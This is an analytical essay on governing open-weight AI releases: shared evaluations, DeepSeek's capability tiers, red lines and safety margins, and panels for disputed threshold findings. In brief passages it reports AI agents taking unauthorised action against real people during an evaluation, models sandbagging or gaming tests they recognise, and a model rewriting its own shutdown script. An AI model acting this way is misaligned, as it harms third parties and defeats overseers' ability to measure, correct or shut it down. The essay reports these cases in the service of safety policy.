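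Kimi K3's results on cyberattack ability look reassuring or worrying depending on which model it is compared with. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with K3's score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. But someone who could not use those models without their safeguards might have been using GLM-5.2, and K3 was a clear improvement on it.

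### An evaluation with no consequence attached

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, as announced, after eleven days of hosted access. The institutes' report had not specified a score that should delay the release, and it included no request to Moonshot. If K3 had matched the American models, the two governments might have tried to persuade Moonshot to wait, but they would have had only four days to do so.

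The assessment was still worth doing because it gave defenders independent figures before the weights were released. They had not always had such figures in advance. For example, NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, had not published an assessment of GLM-5.2 until July 17, when that model's weights were already public.

The joint assessment may also have influenced Moonshot's next release. On October 24 the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and practice environments. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Another possible explanation is that Moonshot was responding to the export controls on AI hacking tools that China had proposed the week before.

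This time, Moonshot supplied the figures itself. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praised the company for being frank about measuring and reducing the model's ability to write exploits, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the results until the weights were released.

### What rivals could share

The least demanding form of shared evaluation is a common set of tests that each developer runs on its own models. For the results to be comparable, developers must also agree on assumptions about who might misuse a model. Zhang argues that evaluators should specify the misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. They should do this before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, so that they cannot adjust the assumptions to suit the results. OpenAI assumed a misuser with millions of dollars, while Thinking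 Machines' account does not specify a budget. Both companies found little added risk, but they may have assumed misusers with different resources.

Some international work on common methods has begun. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had met in Seoul to continue setting out best practice.

Common tests are unreliable if developers run them alone, because a dangerous model that was fine-tuned half-heartedly can score as low as a harmless one. A developer that wants to publish has a strong incentive to stop early. Someone else needs to do the fine-tuning or check that the developer tried hard enough, as METR did for OpenAI.

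Rivals could solve this by sharing one group of specialists, who would test every participant's model in the same way. The group could also fine-tune the published reference models once and let everyone use the results, which would avoid the uneven comparison in the gpt-oss study. The Kimi K3 assessment was a modest version of this, in which two governments shared the work and issued joint findings.

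Under mutual recognition, each side would test its own models and accept the other's results. A Chinese institute might examine Moonshot's models and an American one OpenAI's, so neither developer would have to give its weights to a foreign government. This approach requires the most trust, but once the weights are published, the other side can download the model and repeat the tests. If the original evaluators had hidden something, their rivals would have a good chance of finding out. The discovery would come too late to affect that model's release, but the risk of it would give evaluators a reason to be honest if they wanted their next report accepted.

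### What stands in the way

A developer may be willing to give away a finished model but want to keep its training methods secret. METR had to accept restrictions on what it could publish even about another American organisation's tests. Developers would presumably be more reluctant to send unreleased weights abroad, for example from Moonshot to Washington or from OpenAI to Beijing. Hosted fine-tuning would help, as would letting foreign evaluators work under supervision on the developer's machines.

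Some test materials are hazardous in themselves, because a set of questions and answers that can measure dangerous knowledge may also teach it. OpenAI used several published biology benchmarks as training data for a more dangerous version of gpt-oss. It described that training only in outline and did not release the resulting weights.

Publishing a test also makes it less reliable, because the answers can end up in the next model's training data. For this reason, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 laboratory protocols that nobody could find online. But if evaluators keep the questions secret, a rival has to trust that the test is fair. A neutral institute could hold the questions and show them to a few vetted experts from each side.

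Good testing is expensive as well. OpenAI assumed a misuser could spend millions of dollars on computing, and it recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to provide the human scores for one protocol test. Few smaller developers could do the same. Tse and colleagues suggest simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier, and UK AISI has released software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Hacking tests also need secure facilities. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one routine evaluation.

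Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test, and that some exploit loopholes in it. If a model does worse on purpose, its low score is weak evidence of low ability. Fine-tuning that rewards success probably makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain, but evaluators cannot be sure that it has brought out everything the model can do.

Favourable test results are difficult to interpret. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

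A developer benefits from weak testing if an agreement allows release unless evaluators prove the model dangerous. If the agreement instead requires proof of safety, the developer may never be able to release a model near the frontier. The parties therefore have to decide before testing begins what happens to the weights if the results are inconclusive.

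## Capability thresholds that decide whether weights are withheld

A capability threshold is a rule that attaches a consequence, such as requiring extra approval or withholding the weights, to a level of dangerous capability. Test results stop a release only if someone has decided in advance which results are too dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI published their scores for Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due, but there was no rule for how to act on them.

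Two Chinese documents from late 2026 set thresholds specifically for open weights. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which any developer can adopt. In December, DeepSeek published a policy for its own models.

### Red lines, reference models and safety margins

A red line is a threshold defined by an unacceptable outcome. For example, developers might agree never to publish a model that can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. The threshold stays the same even if other models become more capable.

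A relative threshold compares a new model with those already available. For example, developers might agree not to release any model that is better at hacking than the best existing open-weight model. This is much easier to apply than an absolute threshold, because evaluators can run the same tests on both models without working out what the scores mean for real targets such as hospitals. If people can already download a model that writes exploits, the marginal risk of releasing another equally good one is small. Tse and colleagues call the added risk minimal when an open model only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The drawback is that the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better open-weight model.

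A safety margin is a required distance below a red line. Suppose evaluators score hacking ability from 0 to 100 and judge that a model scoring 60 would cross the line. Their candidate scores 48, which is 12 points below it. They think a skilled misuser could get 4 points more out of the model than they did, and that better software could add another 5 over the next two years. That leaves a margin of 3 points, which a small mistake about where the red line lies could eliminate.

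### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals.

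DeepSeek rates a candidate separately in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that its overall benchmark ranking plays no part. This is sensible, because a model with mediocre average scores could still be unusually good at hacking. A model with strong general ability can also be weak at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in general ability even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training.

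In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled interfaces. These comparisons produce three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, risk-reducing measures, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
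| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

A model that reaches L3 in any single area triggers the strictest rule. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that at L2, DeepSeek says it will prefer measures that still work after release. Filtering the training data would be an example, unlike a filter on DeepSeek's own servers.

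The red lines come from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. Five red lines cover DeepSeek's four areas because chemical and biological risks each have their own. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

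### Separate approval and tests without filters

DeepSeek approves hosted service and release of the weights separately, so a model cleared for hosted use does not automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. DeepSeek could therefore withhold an L3 model's weights and still earn income by selling access to it, which makes the threshold less costly to follow.

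The assessment covers what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. The distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose provider controls its training. The absence of such a tendency is much less reassuring when weights are published, because a user can train it into a model that already has the ability.

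Every candidate for open release must also go through the tests with DeepSeek's service safeguards switched off. In a recent assessment by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters, compared with 12 per cent with them on. The higher figure is the relevant one for downloaded copies, which run without those filters.

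Switching off the filters is only part of worst-case testing, in which testers would also train away the model's refusals and give it specialist skills. Omitting these steps could change the model's tier. If DeepSeek rates the unmodified weights just below the strongest open-weight model, a few weeks of harmful fine-tuning might put them above it. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the reference model in the same way, which OpenAI lacked the resources to do for all of gpt-oss's rivals.

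### Who approves a release, and what stays unpublished

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee reviews major changes to the risk management policy, receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and may invite outside experts when needed.

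DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which protects the test results from some commercial pressure. The release decision is less protected because the committee making it includes people from the model and product teams, who presumably want their work to reach users.

DeepSeek is to state in each model card, the public document that accompanies a release, that it assessed the model under the policy. It will also list the risk areas, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for the release. DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, and it relies on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits. A reader could therefore learn that DeepSeek considered an L3 model safely below a red line, but not how far below or which test result would have put it above.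 METR had much the same problem when OpenAI did not disclose its biology thresholds.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a biological weapon might help someone build one. DeepSeek could still show the analysis to outside experts in confidence. 程 also points out that nobody in the industry has settled how to quantify such a margin, so the numbers may be missing partly because they don't exist yet.

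By December 4 the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which described the policy from copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or having second thoughts. A company can revise or abandon its own policy because it has made no promise to another party. The tiers are more interesting as a draft agreement among several developers.

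### The framework's zones and four factors

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and some monitoring of public feedback. The risk must be acceptable for the original model and for any versions users might make, including those modified to remove refusals.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might give the weights to vetted researchers, expand access in stages, or offer hosted access while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation. The developer cannot withdraw a published model, so if one later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to deal with the consequences.

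Open-weight models differ most from hosted models in the yellow zone, because the safeguards that can keep a hosted model available there don't work on private copies. Tse and colleagues therefore reserve immediate, unrestricted publication for the green zone, whereas DeepSeek allows public download at its L2 tier if the committee approves.

Four factors determine where the thresholds should lie:

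- Deployment environment covers where people use the model, what rules apply there and who can oversee it.
- Threat source covers the people, faults and accidents that could lead to harm.
- Enabling capability is what a well-resourced user could get the model to do after modifying it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses a threshold when the combined danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. DeepSeek's red-line analysis uses those three factors but, according to 观察者网, leaves out resilience.

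In their framework, Tse and colleagues prefer a single judgment about all four factors to a score for each. They have good reason, since a model's hacking ability matters more where hospitals run old software, and a separate pass mark for each factor would miss this. But two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong. An agreement between rivals would need to specify at least some test results that put a model in the yellow or red zone whatever its developer thinks about the other factors.

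DeepSeek lists loss of control as one of four risk areas for open releases. Tse and colleagues include it among their red lines but not in their list of risks that open release makes worse, because substantial evidence is lacking. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

### The argument for lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model, and the developer's filters and bans stop 950 of them. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can misuse the model, twenty times as many as before, even though it is no more capable. The developer could compensate only by publishing a less capable model.

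Public weights also reach every kind of misuser at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. One group's work can help another, as when a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result for ordinary users to download. A threshold based on what the typical user could do alone would therefore be too high.

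The argument depends on hosted models' safeguards working. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can sometimes use a provider's own fine-tuning service to override safety training, and that people have misused closed models through ordinary interfaces. If a hosted model's filters stopped only half of the people trying to misuse it, publishing the weights would only double the number of successful misusers. Tse and colleagues also accept that open communities may find threats and build defences, which could justify raising the thresholds over time. They do not say how much lower the thresholds for open weights should be, and the difference probably varies a good deal between hacking and biology.

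### How a model changes tier without changing

Under DeepSeek's policy, a candidate model's tier depends partly on what other companies do. The table follows a hypothetical candidate whose hacking score stays at 62, above the red line of 60.

| Event | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | Candidate's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes the candidate | 55 | 60 | L3 |
| A closed developer launches a better model | 55 | 75 | L2 |
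| A rival publishes stronger weights | 66 | 75 | L1 |

The candidate is over the red line in all three rows. At L3, DeepSeek could not document a safety margin and would have to withhold the weights. At L2, it would still have to do a red-line analysis, which should show the same problem. At L1, it would only have to do the standard assessment. The weights might stay private even then, because DeepSeek says it will not publish any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it would not have to do the red-line analysis, which is the step most likely to reveal the danger. An agreement based on these tiers could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed score.

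These changes could happen quickly. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If that gap holds, a model that matches the closed frontier today could become L1 within about half a year. OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss shifted in the same way when competitors released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

When a rival publishes stronger weights, misusers gain another option, so the marginal risk of releasing the candidate falls. They may gain very little from a stronger closed model, because its safeguards still limit what they can do with it. A move from L3 to L2 after such a launch is therefore weak evidence that publication has become safer. The best argument for the move is that defenders can use the new closed model to find and fix weaknesses, but this takes time, and the tier changes on the day of the launch.

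The closed frontier can also move backward, as it did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the strongest hosted model, on June 12. If DeepSeek had been using its tiers then, a candidate slightly weaker than Fable 5 but stronger than every other hosted model might have moved from L2 to L3, and back to L2 when Fable 5 returned on July 1. Fixing the list of reference models when testing begins would prevent such accidental changes. It would also stop a developer from waiting for a convenient launch to ask for a new rating on the same test results.

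### Small steps to a red line

A rule based only on marginal risk does not prevent the gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues warned of. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 for hacking, the red line is again at 60, and developers agree that no release may exceed the strongest open-weight model by more than 5 points. If five companies then publish models one after another, each scoring 5 points higher than the last, the fifth model scores 65 and crosses the red line even though every release followed the rule.

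| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Every company obeys the rule, and the fifth model reaches the red line. In general, if the strongest open model starts at c, the red line is at R and each release adds d points, reaching the line takes (R − c)/d releases, rounded up. Here that is 20/4, or five releases, which would take ten months at one release every two months.

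A stricter limit on each step would only slow this down. If each release added 2 points, the red line would be ten releases away, and developers might respond by publishing twice as often. The agreement needs a limit on the total increase. It could require every candidate to be at most 10 points above the strongest open model available on a fixed date, which would stop the third release in the table. A safety margin of 10 points below the red line would stop it too. The margin is the better rule if the parties know roughly where the red line is. The limit on the total increase is useful when they don't, though they would have to keep moving the date forward as outsiders published stronger models.

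DeepSeek's policy partly accounts for this problem by requiring each risk estimate to record the model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. It would also require a red-line analysis of each of the five models in the table, because all would be L2 or higher at release. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold. Neither approach makes one company responsible for the five models' combined effect, so the signatories would need to keep a shared record of it.

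Counting only the highest score can miss how releases also add up by giving more people access to a capability. A model that scores 55 doesn't raise the best score if one scoring 56 has already been released, but it may still make that capability available to many more people if it runs on a laptop and the older model needs a rack of expensive chips.

### Whether open models should stay behind the frontier

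Ben Brooks, who formerly led public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, objects to keeping open models behind the frontier. His objection is strong when a threshold depends on comparison with closed models, because this gives closed developers some control over what open ones may publish. If closed developers slowed down, open developers would have to as well, whether or not their models were dangerous. In an area where even the best models were harmless, the comparison would delay releases for no benefit.

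The effects on power and competition matter too. Open weights let more countries and companies develop, study and govern advanced AI, which Tse and colleagues count as a benefit. A permanent lag would leave everyone else dependent on a few providers for the strongest systems.

DeepSeek's rule is milder than a ban on reaching the frontier. It allows the release of an L3 model if the red-line analysis finds a sufficient margin. The tiers also concern only four risk areas, so an open-weight model could lead the world in medicine or translation without reaching L3. This answers much of the objection, but less of it for programming, where ordinary skill overlaps heavily with hacking skill. The other reply is that if open models caught up completely, defenders would lose the preparation time that AISI described.

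Comparing models with the closed frontier seems most useful for deciding which ones need closer examination. A model that matches the frontier may have abilities that nobody has much experience defending against yet. But the decision to withhold it should depend on whether it crosses the red line, because matching another company's product is not in itself a harm.

Another objection is that some dangerous releases may still be worth accepting. Many useful technologies also help criminals, and withholding a model denies it to people who would have used it well. Tse and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. DeepSeek also weighs misuse against defensive benefits, such as letting security teams run a model locally.

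A more resilient society could tolerate a more capable open model, for example if hospitals patched their systems quickly and companies that make DNA screened every order. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a model released in Hangzhou or San Francisco also reaches countries whose hospitals have no security team. A threshold that relies on resilience should probably use the resilience of less prepared countries, at least for harms that those countries could not contain.

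Because a release is irreversible, there is a further reason for caution even when it looks worthwhile on average. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits of 10 units a year for five years, or 50 in all, but might also cause a disaster with a harm of 1,000 units. The developer thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 8 per cent, so the expected harm is 40.5 units and the expected gain from publishing now is 9.5. If the developer could find out which chance was right by waiting six months, it would lose 5 units of benefit. It would then publish if the chance was 0.1 per cent, for an expected gain of 44 units, and withhold the model if the chance was 8 per cent, for a gain of zero. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 22 units, more than twice the gain from publishing immediately.

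The numbers are invented, and six months of study might reveal nothing, in which case waiting would only delay the benefits. But the example shows that even for a model whose benefits outweigh its risks, that balance is not enough to settle whether to release the weights, because most of the useful learning has to come before release.

### When an outsider publishes first

After signatories withhold a dangerous model, a company outside the agreement may publish an equally capable one. The signatories would then give up the benefits of release, while people seeking to misuse the model would have a free substitute. Few developers would sign an agreement without an exception for this case. If the exception is too broad, however, signatories could release anything as dangerous as what the least careful outsider has published.

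If a developer outside the agreement releases a model above the threshold, a relative threshold automatically frees signatories to release comparable models, because the outsider's model becomes the new reference. A red line is fixed, so the agreement needs a clause on what signatories may do in that case, which Tse and colleagues do not propose.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its own safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An open-weight developer could make the same announcement, but it would struggle to promise stronger safeguards because users can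 remove them.

The clause should apply only once the outsider's weights are available for download. An announcement is not enough, because companies miss release dates and exaggerate test scores. Hosted access is not enough either, because the host can still refuse or ban misusers. Before anyone relies on the clause, evaluators should run the same worst-case tests on the outsider's model as on the signatories' models. A waiting period of perhaps a month after the weights become public would give them time to finish. Whoever settles disputes about thresholds could also decide whether the models are equivalent.

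A clause that lifts the duty to withhold once an outsider has published a model above the red line should limit what signatories may publish in response. Suppose the red line for hacking is a score of 60, an outsider publishes a model that scores 65, and two signatories have models that score 63 and 70. If the clause cancels the duty entirely, both signatories can publish, and the top score among open models rises from 65 to 70. If it permits releases only up to the outsider's level, the model scoring 70 stays private. The permission should also apply only to hacking, because the outsider's release does not reduce the marginal risk of a model that is dangerous in biology.

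Two models with equal scores may not pose equal risks. If a developer outside the agreement had released a dangerous model as large as Kimi K3, releasing an equally capable model the size of GLM-5.3 would still substantially help criminals who could not run the larger one. The comparison should therefore include the hardware each model needs and how easily someone can fine-tune it.

It is less clear whether the clause should ever allow a release that crosses a red line. The argument for allowing it is that the capability is already public, so a second release changes little. That is plausible when the models are close substitutes and many people have downloaded the first. It is less plausible in the first few weeks, when repositories and hosting companies may still be removing the outsider's model and defenders are fixing the weaknesses it can exploit. A second release from a well-known developer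 could undo some of that work. The waiting period should at least be long enough for the signatories to see whether the outsider's model is spreading.

A signatory could also create its own excuse for release by passing weights to a friendly company outside the agreement. Under the clause, a developer should gain no permission from weights that came from its own laboratory, whether through a subsidiary, a sale or a leak. Other signatories should still be able to rely on a leaked model, because it is as good a substitute for theirs as one that an outsider published deliberately.

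## Settling disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

A threshold finding is a formal decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Competent evaluators can disagree about a finding even when they have tested the same model weights. Unless the parties have agreed how to settle such disagreements, the developer makes the final decision, because it holds the weights and can publish them.

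### Why evaluators reach different findings

Evaluators who put more work into a model usually draw out more of its capabilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test until the company trained away its refusals. Two teams could run the same agreed test on the same model and disagree about whether it crossed a threshold because one spent a week on fine-tuning and the other spent two months.

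Scores are also noisy, especially on long tasks that evaluators can run only a few times. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the result would not settle whether that rate was above a threshold of 20 per cent.

Unclear wording causes disputes that testing cannot settle. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without defining them measurably. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a better threshold for hacking, which an AI system reaches when it solves,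 half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. People could still argue about which challenges to use, but they could do so before anyone had a model to release.

Commercial interests make these disputes worse, even when nobody lies. A developer with a model ready to publish has a reason to stop testing early, while a rival that sells hosted access benefits from testing until it finds evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

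### How METR and Anthropic differed

In November 2026, METR published an account of how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research that differed from Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not release its models' weights, and crossing the threshold commits it to measures such as logging all critical AI development work, not to withholding a model. But the case is unusually well documented, and similar disagreements could easily arise over open-weight models.

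Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to cross the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. If models would normally become 9 times better in a year by some measure, a doubled rate would make them 81 times better, which is two years' progress in one.

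Anthropic had already had to clarify this threshold, acknowledging that readers could take an earlier version to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from Anthropic's figures on code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. If so, the threshold would have been crossed on the second reading. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes something like a tenfold increase in researchers' effective labour, because research also needs computing power and new ideas get harder to find.

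Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The two organisations' views were therefore much closer than "crossed" and "not crossed" would suggest.

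METR also made its own estimate from internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depended on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including them raised it from about 1.7.

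An agreement that doesn't state a standard of proof can lead to opposite findings from the same evidence. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough spread of probabilities, there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above two. A panel would then have said no if asked whether progress had probably doubled, but yes if asked whether a doubling was plausible.

### What "expect" adds to a threshold

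On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about the direction of the company's research. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted evidence, had already concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

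Including expectations helps because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Zinner points out that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The filing also left out which models Anthropic had in mind and how much acceleration it expected.

Open-weight agreements also need to account for expected capabilities, because people will keep finding better ways to use a model after its weights are published, but this provision should be narrower than Anthropic's. For example, the parties could count a threshold as crossed if evaluators observe the agreed score or expect a skilled misuser to reach it within two years of publication. Before testing begins, the parties would agree on how much improvement to assume from better fine-tuning and software. Without these limits, a challenger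 could block almost any model by predicting that it will eventually become dangerous.

### Who should make the finding

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own committee | It already has the weights and the experts, so it can act quickly | Its members work for the company that wants to publish |
| A jointly appointed panel | Both sides help to choose it | A party may obstruct appointments |
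| A government institute | It has secure facilities and can handle classified evidence | Foreign developers may not trust it |
| A majority vote of signatories | It is simple, and everyone has a say | Companies vote on a competitor's product |

A developer's committee can sensibly make the initial finding, but it should not settle a dispute about its own work. DeepSeek's ethics committee, for example, includes people from the model and product teams. Stelling and colleagues found that company policies often don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A separate oversight body helps only if it uses its powers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

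Government institutes are better placed to test for weapons risks, and UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that two such institutes can work together. But Moonshot would have good reason to object if an American agency could block its releases, as would OpenAI if a Chinese agency could block its own.

Voting can work well among independent experts. If five experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 84 per cent of the time. Signatories are not independent in this way. Three companies that sell hosted models might all vote against a free competitor for the same reason and outvote the other two signatories.

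A jointly appointed panel is therefore the best choice for disputes, with government institutes supplying tests and secure rooms. The nearest existing example in AI is the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation, assess the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed but had no editorial control. But METR had no decision to make about releases, so the companies had less to lose than they would in a dispute heard by a panel.

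The agreement has to make the panel's finding binding. In April 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* required independent verification for high-stakes decisions. By August, METR had revised the corresponding line so that outside assessment "may inform decisions". A developer could comply fully with the later wording while ignoring everything the assessors told it. The change is not evidence that any company weakened its policy, because METR wrote these drafts as examples based on successive versions of the EU's code of practice.

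### From challenge to decision

The procedure could begin when evaluators send their threshold finding to all signatories, along with a digital fingerprint of the tested file. The developer could challenge a finding that the model is above the threshold, while other signatories, the evaluators and named government institutes could challenge a finding that it is below. Employees and outside researchers should be able to send evidence to an evaluator in confidence, but letting anyone start a case would overwhelm the panel.

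A panel of five seems large enough to cover fine-tuning, statistics and the risk area in dispute. Each side would choose one member, and the other three would come from a list that the signatories approved before any dispute arose. Nobody on that list should work for a signatory or own shares in one. Anthropic's policy has a good description of the outside reviewers to look for: "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested".

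The agreement also needs a way to appoint an adjudicator when the parties cannot agree on one. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 refers technical disputes about Indian dams to a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer. If India and Pakistan cannot agree on an expert, a third party they have chosen in advance appoints one or, failing that, the World Bank does. Under Annexure F, the expert's decision is final and binding on matters within the expert's competence. This worked for the Baglihar dam, where the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer. He decided in 2007 that the dam should be lower, as Pakistan wanted, but that India could keep its spillway gates.

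The panel needs the actual weights, including any versions that the developer or evaluators have already fine-tuned for harmful tasks, because ordinary hosted access is not enough. It can work under supervision on the developer's machines if it can do its own fine-tuning. METR (2026) had hosted access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before launch and said it was not verifying compliance with any particular threshold.

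Developers will want to protect their secrets, and some evidence about weapons should stay secret anyway. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker protection. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication altogether. In a dispute, the panel should see everything. The developer could ask it to remove sensitive details from the published decision, but not to change the result or conceal that secret evidence decided it. The challenger's staff would see only a summary, since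 they may work for a rival.

A possible timetable is:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluators circulate their finding and the file's fingerprint |
| 10 | Deadline for challenges, with supporting evidence |
| 14 | The panel is complete and dismisses any baseless challenge |
| 35 | The panel finishes its own tests |
| 42 | The panel publishes its decision |
| 45 | Deadline for an appeal |
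| 55 | Appeal decision |

This is fast. Lafitte took about 21 months, and World Trade Organization (WTO) panels normally have six months under the 1994 Dispute Settlement Understanding. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months, so a dispute that long could be mostly moot by the time it was settled. Three weeks of testing should be enough to repeat the disputed tests and try some better fine-tuning, but probably not to design new tests. The panel could extend the timetable once, by two weeks. If a developer is late in supplying the weights, the deadline should be paused until it does. If the panel misses the deadline, the evaluators' original finding should stand.

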